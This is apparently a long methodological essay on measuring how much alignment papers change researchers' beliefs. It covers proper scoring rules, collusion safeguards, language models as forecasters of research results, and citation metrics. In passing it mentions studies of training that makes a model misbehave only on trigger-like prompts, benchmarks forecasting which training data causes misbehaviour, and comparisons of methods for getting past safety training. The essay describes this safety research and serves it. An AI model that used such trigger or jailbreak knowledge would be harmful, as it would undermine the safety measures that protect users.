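The scheme assumes that the evaluator is competent and impartial, and that panellists believe this. With a squared penalty, a panellist does best by reporting the credence she expects the evaluator to reach, on average. If she trusts the evaluator to weigh the fuller evidence as she would, this is her own current credence, because she can't expect new evidence to raise or lower it on average. But if she believes 40% and expects the evaluator to reach 70% because he likes this kind of research, her best report is 70%.

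The experiment could test only whether others could predict Van Nostrand's conclusions, not whether she was right. She was consistent when she reread her notes a week later or spent three more hours on a claim, but she could still have been wrong. Before reaching her conclusions, she had read the forecasters' sources and arguments with their predictions removed. This saved her some work, but it gave forecasters a way to influence the judgement they were predicting. When she later saw the predictions, she changed none of her answers.

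Panellists gain nothing by colluding here unless they also involve the evaluator. For an alignment panel, the evaluator could spend two weeks rerunning the code and testing the main claim of each sampled paper, without seeing the panel's comments. This seems the best available remedy because it ties the payments, at least loosely, to the evidence. If the claim is narrow enough, an independent replication would be even better.

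### Safeguards for a small field

Schemes that compare answers work best with strangers, and alignment researchers often know one another. Panellists may have worked with the authors, attended the same seminar on the paper, or applied for the same grants. Their evidence then isn't independent, and researchers from opposing schools don't share a prior. Panellists could also coordinate without communicating, since each might guess that praising a well-liked laboratory is the safe answer. Lehmann concludes that the evidence does not yet justify using these schemes in science, policy or business, and notes that simply asking people mostly works well. A sensible organiser would therefore use a proper scoring rule for result questions, random checks for some hypothesis questions, and flat pay for the rest. Some cheaper precautions would reduce the remaining misreporting.

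Anonymity protects a junior researcher who thinks a famous laboratory's paper taught her nothing, but it also protects liars from embarrassment. The organiser should therefore keep a private list to match each person's answers from before and after the results, and look for patterns over many papers. In a subfield with three specialists, removing the names won't hide who said what, so the organiser should publish only the results for a larger group.

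The survey organiser should ask panellists to disclose recent collaborations, shared employers, competing papers and public positions on the question. Excluding everyone with any connection might leave nobody who understands the work, so she can exclude only close collaborators and direct competitors. She can then calculate the score with and without the remaining panellists who disclosed a conflict. If the two figures are close, the conflicts probably had little effect on the score.

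Sealed answers prevent people from adjusting their priors once they know the result. The organiser locks the first survey before the authors see their results, and can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file so that others can detect any later change without seeing the answers. Sealing also stops panellists from copying each other. A friend of the authors can still understate her prior, but this helps them only if the experiment succeeds, which she doesn't yet know.

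A trimmed average limits the damage from a few extreme answers. If 27 panellists contribute 0.12 bits each and three friends contribute 1.97 each, the ordinary average is 0.30. Dropping the three highest and three lowest scores brings it back to 0.12. But if six of the 30 are friends, the trimmed average is still 0.35. Trimming can also discard the score of an honest specialist who learned the most, so the organiser should decide how much to trim before seeing any scores and should publish the untrimmed average too.

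Panellists don't need to know which papers are up for a reward. If they read twelve papers and the funder draws three by lot after the second survey, a lie about any one paper has only a one in four chance of affecting an award. A panellist determined to help a friend can still lie, but she risks contradicting herself and losing money on the result questions for a paper that probably won't be drawn.

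## Language models as forecasters of research results

If 30 researchers each spend an hour on a paper, scoring 100 papers takes 3,000 hours that they could spend on research. A language model can read the same papers and answer the same questions in an afternoon. It also has no co-authors or grant applications that could bias its answers.

Another advantage of a model over a human panel is that it can still give a prior without hindsight bias after a paper is published, provided the paper came out after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end). A funder could use a model to score last year's papers even if nobody surveyed researchers at the time.

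The procedure is the same as for people. The organiser describes the experiment without its results, asks the model for probabilities, reveals the results, asks again and scores the change. She should put the second set of questions to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the first answers, so that it can't try to stay consistent with them. She can also show other copies an unrelated paper, or the same paper with its results reversed, though human researchers would rightly object to being shown false results themselves.

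### Using belief change to steer automated research

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that already measures a language model's beliefs before and after every experiment. The program, from the University of Massachusetts and the Allen Institute for AI, explores a dataset without a set question. The model proposes a hypothesis, and the program writes and runs code to test it. The program then favours lines of inquiry whose earlier results changed the model's beliefs.

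To measure a belief, the program asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true. If the answer is "true" *k*₀ times before the results and *k*₁ times after them, the two beliefs are

$$\text{prior} = \text{Beta}(1+k_0,\; 1+n-k_0) \qquad \text{posterior} = \text{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\; 1+2n-k_0-k_1)$$

A beta distribution is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and its mean is the first of its two parameters divided by their sum. Agarwal and colleagues use "Bayesian surprise" to mean the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the curves for belief before and after the result, which measures how much the belief shifted rather than how improbable the result was. The program counts a shift only if the mean crosses 50%.

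If a model answers "true" 3 times out of 10 before the results and 9 times out of 10 afterwards, the mean rises from 33% to 59%, which counts because it crosses 50%, and the divergence is 2.6 bits. But because the posterior pools both rounds of answers, a model that switched from ten "false" answers to ten "true" ones would end up at only 50%. A model that answered "true" 3 times out of 10 in both rounds would have a divergence of 0.12 bits despite learning nothing, because the extra answers narrow the curve. The 50% rule discards that last case, but a funder would do better to ask the model for a probability before and after the results.

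With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the program found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods did. People with scientific degrees then judged hypotheses from four of the datasets. They found 67% of those chosen by belief change surprising, compared with 11% of those chosen by asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising. Comparing two sets of the model's answers therefore worked much better than asking it directly, though about a third of the hypotheses chosen this way did not surprise people.

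### Predicting results in AI research

Many alignment papers report how a model scores on some test. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can predict such scores from a description of the test. Its benchmark, PRECOG, contains 2,290 results from 1,519 papers. The descriptions omit dataset names and all results. On results reported in 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. On the 63 results from safety tests, GPT-5's average error was 15.8 points, and the error fell to 9.9 on the predictions in which it expressed most confidence.

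An error of that size leaves most questions about results open. If the errors follow a bell curve and the model predicts that a lie-detection probe will catch 55% of lies, there is still about a 39% chance that the probe will catch more than 60%. This uncertainty is acceptable in a prior if the probability the model gives for that outcome is close to 39% rather than 5%.

Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict which of two research ideas will perform better, such as two methods of getting past a model's safety training. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) found that leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could look up earlier papers. Further training on 6,000 pairs of older ideas raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 77% on 1,585 newer pairs. The trained model was right on 21 of 33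 pairs from unpublished projects, though random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports the same 77% with a much smaller model, while GPT-5 without extra training scored 61%. The main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so it is weaker evidence about predicting future research. But the paper also reports that the skill carried over to newer results from other fields.

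The closest test to alignment itself is *Alignment Forecasting*, the September 2026 benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about which training data will produce which misbehaviour. One of its measures is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast.

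A purpose-built system scored 0.80. In it, an AI agent reads the training examples, and a model rates how strongly they push towards the misbehaviour in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these two ratings with how often the misbehaviour in question appeared in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so a forecaster who always answered 22% would have scored better, at 0.172. A model can therefore rank cases well while stating poor probabilities, and belief-shift scores depend on the probabilities. The benchmark also measures misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so even good forecasts may not hold for open-ended conversations.

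### Newer models and laboratory experiments

The most recent results come from the natural sciences. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to eight hours, a computer and web access to rank sets of experiments by their measured outcomes. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best set-up averaged 0.478 and the worst 0.227. GPT-6 Astra took about five times as long at its highest effort as at medium effort but did not produce better rankings. The researchers chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's trial scores, so these figures don't show how well models would do on typical experiments.

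The models' rankings agreed with one another more (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), which limits the value of a panel made up of models. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations, averaging *N* models would give a correlation with the truth of roughly

$$\frac{0.33\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1+0.52(N-1)}}$$

That is 0.41 for four models and 0.44 for thirteen, and can never exceed 0.46. Thirteen models are therefore far from equivalent to thirteen independent panellists, and because they agree so closely, the error bars on their average score would be misleadingly narrow.

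A model's accuracy also depends on the type of question. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, although always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. It was right 79% of the time when asked which of four approaches would make an advance possible. Funders should therefore be wary of asking a model whether someone will achieve something, and should instead ask it what a planned experiment will find.

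### People and models on the same questions

Several teams gave the same questions to language models and people. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025.

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 140 predictions (Park and colleagues) | Off by 13.6 points | Off by 19.6 points |
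| Better of two ideas, 45 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | 64.4% right after extra training | 48.9% right |
| Natural-science experiments (Sehwag and colleagues) | 14–26% right | About 20% right |

The human samples are small. Seven researchers made all the predictions in the first row. In the second row, groups of five specialists voted on each pair. The model predicted 29 pairs correctly, and the specialists predicted 22.

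In the natural sciences, people had a clear advantage over the models in judging which outcomes they could predict. Their predictions were correct about 5% of the time when they judged that an outcome couldn't be predicted without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they judged it highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. GPT-5's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy on PRECOG, so a funder has to check whether a model's confidence is informative on her own questions.

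A funder who wants to measure what researchers learned needs forecasts that resemble the researchers' own, even if other forecasts would be more accurate. Suppose the community gives a result a 20% chance, a well-trained model gives it 60%, and it turns out to be true. The community's surprise is 2.3 bits and the model's is 0.7. Because the model's forecast was better, using it would understate how much the paper surprised the field. Training a model to predict results could therefore make it a worse substitute for the panel, and it would be better to train it to predict the panel's answers.

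### Guessing the experiments

An August 2026 test measured whether models could predict the rest of an alignment paper from its main finding. The testers took four recent papers, hid everything except the main claim, and had seven models propose up to 64 follow-up experiments each. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether the proposals, including its own, matched experiments the researchers had run. Together, the models proposed 8 of the 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from another, 7 of 9 from a third and 2 of 7 from the last.

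This tests whether models can guess which experiments researchers ran, not what the results were. A proposal counted as a match even if the model predicted the opposite result. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. The hardest paper showed that mixing harmful and harmless training examples can produce a model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the harmful ones. Five of its seven hidden experiments concerned one training technique that the main claim didn't mention. The models instead proposed other reasonable studies, such as asking someone who hadn't seen the training data to find what triggered the misbehaviour.

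Choosing experiments well is another separate skill. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for AI experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Both skills could help a question writer, though neither supplies a prior. A model that can list twenty plausible follow-ups can draft believable decoys or result questions that the organiser might have missed.

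### When the model has already read the paper

If a paper was in a model's training data, the prior the model reports may already reflect the paper's results. Suppose the results moved researchers from 20% to 60%, a divergence of 0.55 bits. A model that has memorized the paper might give 58% before being shown the results and 60% afterwards, a divergence of 0.001 bits. Famous papers are the most likely to be memorized, so the papers that taught the field the most could get the lowest scores.

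Memorization is hard to detect. In the August test, the testers asked each model whether it recognised the paper, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered yes for one from December 2025. A commenter pointed out that neither could have been trained on it, because Haiku 4.5 was released in October 2025 and Sonnet 4.6 had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025.

The testers then asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. For one paper, three models named four of the five authors, but most of that team had also written a well-known earlier paper on the subject. The commenter doubted that any model had memorized any of the four papers, and was more worried about the small sample. They suggested giving a model the title and authors, asking for as many details of the paper as possible, and comparing its answers with guesses from a model too old to have read it.

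Papers that the model can't have seen make a safer test. Tu and colleagues included 16 tasks based on unpublished laboratory experiments, and twelve of their thirteen set-ups ranked these better than chance. Park and colleagues collected 79 new results in September 2025 and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines could index the papers. GPT-5's average error was 15.0 points, close to its error on the main benchmark, so memory probably doesn't explain much of its accuracy on that benchmark.

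Web access can undo these precautions. When Park and colleagues first tried GPT-5's built-in search, it returned enough information to identify about 70% of the papers whose results the model was supposed to predict. They replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. An organiser should do the same or switch search off.

An older model is less likely to have seen a paper's results in training, but it knows less about the field and may forecast less accurately. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, whose knowledge stopped in 2021, the same extra training as GPT-4.1, and it reached only 54%. The best choice is usually the newest model whose training cutoff is several months before the paper's publication, since papers often circulate before they are published.

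### Evidence or rhetoric

Even with a sound prior, a model's posterior may depend too much on how persuasively the authors write. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* gives a reason to check this. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research, mainly in economics and policy, and has compared their ratings with a model's. Its experts placed one paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, while GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th. The model identified 88% of the problems that the experts raised, by its own count, but The Unjournal's staff thought this count too generous because the model seemed to have missed an important flaw in how the paper trained its predictions. Either the model missed serious problems or it gave them too little weight.

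An experiment could test whether good writing caused the high rating, which one example can't show. The organiser would give fresh copies of a model the same methods and results in different forms: only the tables, the paper's full text, or an abstract rewritten to overstate the findings. If the posterior is 50% with the tables and 65% with the exaggerated abstract, wording alone accounts for the 15-point difference, because that abstract contains no extra evidence. The full text can contain extra evidence, so it may legitimately move beliefs.

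Reversing the results provides another check. Suppose the model's credence in the hypothesis rises from 40% to 60% when it reads that the lie-detection probe caught 65% of uninstructed lies. A version of the paper reporting 20% should lower its credence. If its credence rises with either version, the model is responding to the paper's existence rather than its results.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar test on predictions made before any results. They added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas, and their trained system remained about as accurate. This is reassuring about the system's priors, but a paper's discussion section is a much stronger attempt to persuade than a laboratory's name.

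### Comparing the rankings

A funder can test whether models are a usable substitute for researchers by having both score some of the same papers. Suppose she has 100 papers, all newer than the model's training cutoff. The model scores all 100, and a panel of 30 researchers scores 20 of them, chosen at random. The model and the researchers answer the same questions before and after seeing the results. She then ranks the 20 papers by the researchers' average belief shift and again by the model's, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

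The Unjournal's pilot compared GPT-5.2 Pro's quality ratings with those of human experts on 55 papers, each with at least two human evaluations. The correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what they were rating. The Unjournal describes these results as preliminary. They concern quality, but they give some idea of what to expect for belief change.

Whether a correlation of 0.6 is good depends on how well people agree with each other, so the funder should also split her panel at random and compare the halves. With the spreads assumed earlier for a panel of this size (0.2 bits between papers and 0.3 bits of leftover variation), the correlation between the halves would be about 0.87. A model at 0.6 would then be clearly worse than half the panel (15 researchers). If the halves correlated at only 0.6, the model would be about as good a guide as half the panel.

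Twenty papers give only a rough estimate of the correlation. An observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, and even with 60 papers the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.75. The funder should also compare the model's priors with the researchers', because a model might rank papers correctly by accident while starting from beliefs that no researcher holds. If she plans to reward the top five papers, she should check whether the model and the panel put the same ones near the top, because they can disagree there even when the overall correlation is fairly high.

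The shared papers can also correct a model that scores consistently too low or too high. Suppose the model averages 0.20 bits over all 100 papers, but on the 20 shared papers it averages 0.18 and the panel averages 0.30. Adding the difference of 0.12 to the model's overall average gives an estimate of 0.32 bits per paper for what the panel would have learned from all 100. Because the funder chose the shared papers at random, this estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased. The estimate is more precise than the average of the 20 human scores only if the model's scores rise and fall with the panel's.

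The Unjournal spends about $1,700 to have two people evaluate a paper, and estimates that the cost might fall to about $400 if models could reliably do part of the work. A funder whose models pass the check could use the savings to cover more papers. If the models fail, she can still use them to draft questions and decoys. She has to repeat the check whenever she changes models, because a new model will have different priors and more of the papers in its training data.

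## Comparison with citation counts

A funder can look up a paper's citation count in a few seconds. Surveying a panel before and after the results takes weeks and about 30 hours of researchers' time per paper. The survey is worth doing only if it provides information that the citation count doesn't.

### Why researchers cite a paper

A citation shows only that one paper mentioned another. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) note in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* that authors cite earlier work to give background, to refute it or to show an improvement on it, and that they tend to favour well-known scholars, friends and editors.

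Suppose the invented paper on lie detection has 100 citations after two years. Of the citing papers, 35 list it among earlier work on probes, 40 use its collection of instructed lies for some other purpose, 15 build on its claim that all lies leave the same trace, and 10 report that the claim fails on their models. Only the last two groups, 25 papers in total, indicate what their authors think of the hypothesis, and those authors disagree. The count also leaves out some of the people who learned the most, such as a researcher who abandons her project after reading a negative result and so never writes the paper that would have cited it.

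*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey on this question. Researchers who had published papers in 2015 rated how much particular references had influenced their research choices, from "very minor" (the paper would have been much the same without the reference) to "very major" (the reference had motivated the whole project). About 15% of the researchers emailed finished the survey, and 9,380 authors rated 17,154 references, 54% of them as having minor or very minor influence.

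Raw citation counts understate how much more influential highly cited papers are, because each citation to them is more likely to reflect a major influence. A reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of having been a major influence, compared with 15.6% for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Interpolating between these figures gives about 8.5% for a reference with ten citations. At these rates, a paper with 1,000 citations was a major influence on about 156 others, while a hundred papers with ten citations each were a major influence on about 85 in total.

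Fame may explain part of that. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited each reference before asking them to rate its quality. Seeing the count lowered the ratings of references in the less-cited half of their field but made no substantial difference for the more-cited half. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes a related feedback loop, in which researchers who can't read everything start with the most-cited papers, which then get cited even more.

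The survey also measured influence on research choices, which is different from a change of belief. Someone who picks a dataset because everyone else uses it could honestly call it a major influence without changing her mind.

### Attempts to improve the count

Papers in some fields collect citations much faster than papers in others, and older papers have had longer to collect them. Field-normalised counts correct for both. Thelwall and colleagues use

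$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\ln(1+c)}{\text{average of } \ln(1+c) \text{ for papers from the same field and year}}$$

where *c* is the number of citations. The logarithm stops a few enormously cited papers from dominating the average. If that average is 2, a paper with 53 citations scores 3.99/2, or about 2. The result depends on who counts as the field. A database that files alignment papers with the rest of AI will compare them with papers that have a far larger audience.

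Citation-intent labels sort citations by their purpose, such as giving background, using a method or criticising a claim. People or software can assign the labels. They would identify the 10 critical citations in the lie-detection example, but as Teplitskiy and colleagues point out, only the citing authors know whether a reference influenced them.

The disruption index is meant to separate papers that replace earlier work from papers that extend it. It sorts later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references (*i*), those that cite both (*j*), and those that cite only the references (*k*):

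$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 on the disruption index, whose maximum is 1, while a similarly well-cited paper from the Human Genome Project scores −0.017. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index shows how far a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference. In a survey, 20 scholars nominated disruptive and consolidating papers, and the index ranked the disruptive paper above the consolidating one 83% of the time.

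The disruption index has many critics. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers enter the calculation. They relabelled a chart from a recent study and found that the countries with the largest shares of disruptive articles were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), with China in 66th place. They suspect that the index reflects referencing habits in small or underfunded research systems. Longer reference lists also push scores toward zero over time, according to Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Analysts reach opposite conclusions about whether large teams are less disruptive depending on whether they count citations for five years or for more than ten. LMU Munich's *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* describes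 a comparison in which the index did not match scientists' ratings of their own publications, although scientists may not be the best judges of their own work.

The worst flaw for alignment is technical. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes that a publication with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score. If a database lists a forum post but not the links in it, the post will be rated as highly revolutionary whatever it contains.

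### Citations and expert judgements of quality

The best evidence on whether citations track quality comes from the Research Excellence Framework, which periodically grades research at UK universities. At least two specialists judge each piece of work for originality, significance and rigour, and a panel awards it up to four stars. The grades help determine how about £2 billion of funding is distributed each year. Thelwall and colleagues had temporary access to the provisional grades and compared them with normalised citation scores for 87,739 articles published from 2014 to 2018.

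The correlation was positive in all 34 subject areas but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and lowest in the arts and humanities. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a correlation of 0.57 means that the more-cited of two random articles is the better one about 70% of the time. At 0.3 this falls to about 60%, and at 0.02 to about 50%. In every subject, at least one of the 25 most-cited articles did not receive four stars.

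The grades are a flawed standard. Each assessor had to score about 370 pieces of work in about a year. In 11 subject areas, assessors could consult citation data when they disagreed, which would make the two measures look more alike than they are. The authors had also submitted these articles as their best, and citations might separate good work from bad differently in a more ordinary sample.

Citations seem to work better for large groups of papers than for single ones. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018), which used the previous UK exercise, argues that the right comparison is between institutions. It found that in some fields citations agreed with peer review about as well as peer review agreed with itself. That is somewhat reassuring for a funder comparing universities, but a grant programme with a dozen papers is much closer to the case of a single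 paper.

Language models now offer a faster way to estimate quality, because they can grade a paper on the day it comes out. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) summarises tests in which ChatGPT 4o graded articles on the UK scale. Its grades matched expert judgement better than citation indicators did in most fields, though the tests mostly used each department's average grade because grades for individual articles were not available. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that asking 30 times and averaging the answers works better than asking once. The models in these tests were from 2024. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used articles recommended by experts and found only moderate correlations between models' assessments and citation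 indicators, so the two are not interchangeable.

Even a perfect measure of quality would not measure belief change, since a four-star study may confirm what everybody expected.

### Citations after a failed replication

A failed replication is a more direct test of whether citations follow belief, because it should make people trust the original paper less. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three projects had tried to replicate, drawn from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the replications came out. In a large sample of later citations to papers that had failed to replicate, only 12% acknowledged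 the failure.

Experts had also bet on the replications beforehand, and the papers they considered less likely to replicate had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may lower their standards when a result is interesting. If that is right, the pattern might be limited to elite journals, where a weak study gets in only if its result is interesting.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, criticizes the press release for turning 153 more citations into "153 times more". It also objects to calling a paper replicable or not based on whether a single repeat of the study was statistically significant.

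Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, challenges Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's statistics. They used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their average, but the average was 438 and the variance 504,639. This alone doesn't invalidate their result, because their standard errors allow for extra variation. A bigger problem is that Raff found 139 papers in the data, not 80, and could not work out how they had chosen the 80. None of his regressions on the larger set showed more citations for papers that failed to replicate. He then built a model that follows citations year by year and treats each field separately. With it, he found no relationship between reproducibility and citations in psychology, economics or social science, and more citations for reproducible papers in medicine and machine learning. Machine learning is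 the closest of these fields to alignment, although Raff had chosen many of the machine learning papers out of personal interest.

In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 psychology papers over time, which avoids comparing papers that may differ in other ways. They estimated that citations fell by 14% after a failed replication, from about 24 a year to 21. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study, by contrast, more than halved their credence in disappointing findings. The two samples differ, and McDiarmid's participants had just read about the replications, while many citing authors may never have done so. Still, a funder who looked only at citations would have seen a small decline, even though informed psychologists had changed their minds a great deal.

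In economics, criticism seems to have even less effect on citations. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer studied the 56 critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and the original papers' citations did not change even when a comment found substantive problems. Ankel-Peters and colleagues assume that citations reflect what researchers believe, and conclude that the economics literature doesn't correct itself. But the critics and original authors they surveyed often disagreed with each other about whether the original contribution still stood. Economists may have overlooked the comments, read them and rejected them, or accepted them and kept citing the papers for other reasons. Asking a panel for its credences before and after reading a comment would show which of these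 happened.

### Forum posts, preprints and a small field

Alignment researchers publish many results as forum posts or on company websites, which databases of journal and conference papers may not index. If a post persuades ten people and they respond with their own posts, none of that will appear in such a database.

Alex Turner's maze research, which appeared first as a forum post and then as a paper, illustrates the problem, though one case can't show how common it is. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude whose internal activity it had altered to make the model fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner then commented on the forum that his team's work on steering networks had received too few citations and too little credit. He may be right, but he is not a neutral judge, and some of the people who didn't cite him may have learned the idea elsewhere. A second survey of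 the readers who had predicted his results would have shown how much they learned from him.

Forums have their own measure of attention, karma, which comes from readers' votes on each post. LessWrong, a forum with a lot of alignment research, also holds an annual review in which members vote on older posts with hindsight. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the forum published 5,330 posts in 2022. Members nominated 579 of them, and 168 reached the final vote.

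Karma predicts these later judgements only moderately well. One reader compared karma with the final votes in an early LessWrong review and found a correlation of 0.36, or 0.43 without a post that voters had marked down because of its author. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* found a correlation of 0.4 between karma and estimated impact on a forum for the effective altruism movement, but for just eight posts, too few to rule out chance. It also mentions a correlation of 0.47 between karma and the ranking in that forum's review of its first decade. The true relationship could be stronger, because unpopular posts rarely reach a final vote, or weaker, because voters can see a post's karma and may be influenced by it. Review votes also differ from citation counts, and LessWrong covers many subjects besides alignment.

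Citations also take time to accumulate. Thelwall and colleagues allowed at least two years, and by then alignment researchers may have moved on to models that behave differently. Papers keep gaining citations even after their findings have gone out of date. For example, someone who writes in 2027 that METR's 2025 trial no longer describes AI coding tools will add another citation to it.

In a small field, a few groups can supply most of a paper's citations. If a laboratory publishes 15 papers a year and half of them cite its own paper on monitoring, that paper will have about 15 citations after two years even if nobody outside the laboratory has read it. Excluding the authors' own citations helps, but it leaves those from their colleagues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of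 collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. This measures co-authorship rather than citation, but it suggests that the two groups have little contact.

Outside checks are rare too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Some of this is to be expected, because nobody has had time to replicate a new paper's results. But where replications are scarce, a high citation count is even weaker evidence that a result is correct.

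### What citations do better

Citation counts cost nearly nothing to collect, anyone can check them, and they keep accumulating as people publish. They exist even for papers published long before anyone thought of surveying a panel. They also don't require anyone to have asked the right question in advance. If a paper on lie detection turns out to matter because of a footnote about how models represent time, its citations may eventually reflect that, whereas the survey's questions will have covered only lies.

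The greatest advantage of citation counts is that they credit tools. A panel surveyed about Turner's maze results would have given no credit to the group that trained the network, although the experiments depended on its work. Raff found that machine-learning papers that released their code also received more citations, which is reasonable, because released code saves other people time. A funder who looked only at belief change would undervalue datasets, software and benchmarks, because good ones can improve a lot of research without changing anyone's beliefs.

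| | Citation count | Belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | About 30 hours of researchers' time per paper, or 60 with a control group, plus the work of writing questions |
| Delay | Two years or more | A few weeks |
| Coverage | Nearly all journal and conference papers, old and new, but few forum posts | Any kind of publication, but only if someone surveyed the panel in time, and only the questions asked |
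| Ease of gaming | Authors can cite themselves and their friends, and reviewers can demand citations | Panellists can misreport their beliefs, especially when no later event will settle the question |
| What it misses | Whether anyone believed the result, and readers who changed course without publishing | Tools, unexpected uses and influence that takes years to appear |

### A head-to-head test

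Nobody appears to have compared belief change with citation counts on the same papers. A funder could do so with 40 alignment projects due to report within six months, perhaps 30 experiments and 10 tools or datasets. To include dull results, the funder should choose the projects at random from everything under way at several laboratories and grant programmes.

She then recruits 120 researchers. Each reads ten of the papers, so every paper has 30 readers, and answers a survey before and after reading. Each also answers both surveys about five papers they don't read, which gives every paper a control group of 15. The belief score for a paper is the readers' average Kullback-Leibler divergence minus the control group's. Reading takes about 1,200 hours in total. For the other measure, she records each paper's citations after one, two and three years, excluding self-citations, and compares them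 with the average for similar papers from the same months. She counts links from forum posts separately. She publishes both formulas before any results arrive.

After three years, 15 experts who were neither authors nor panellists compare the papers in pairs, which is easier than grading them one at a time. In *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016), researchers picked which of two papers had influenced their own research more. Here the question has to be fair to both measures. "Which paper changed more minds?" would favour the survey, and "Which paper was more influential?" would favour citations. A better question is "Which paper's absence would have left alignment research worse off today?", because it gives credit to useful tools but not to papers that were exciting but wrong. If each expert judges 60 pairs, every paper will appear in about 45 comparisons.

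The experts shouldn't see the citation counts or the belief scores, although they will know which papers are famous. To reduce the effect of fame, the organiser can give them a short file on each paper that lists replications, corrections and later uses. She should also pay for independent replications of ten of the 30 experiments, chosen at random. If the results of papers the experts ranked highly fail to replicate, the experts' verdict is a poor standard for judging either measure.

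With forty papers, the test would reliably detect only a large difference between the two measures' correlations with the verdict. Suppose belief change and citations have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. If belief change has a correlation of 0.7 with the verdict and citations have one of 0.2, the test has nearly a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If those correlations are 0.6 and 0.3, the chance is about 45%, and the funder would need about 90 papers to raise it to 80%.

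If belief change predicts the verdict clearly better than citations do, panels are worth their cost for experiments, and citations are best kept for tools. If citations predict it clearly better, speed is the only reason to use panels. A tie would still favour panels for any decision the funder has to make in the first two years, because the citations won't exist yet.

The two measures might also succeed on different papers. If belief change correlates at 0.5 with the verdict, citations correlate at 0.4 with it, and the two correlate at only 0.2 with each other, a weighted combination would correlate at about 0.59 with the verdict. If neither measure predicts the verdict, the organiser should split the experts at random and check whether the two halves agree. If the halves disagree, the test has shown only that experts can't rank alignment papers after three years, which would be useful to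 know before relying on their opinions to award grants.

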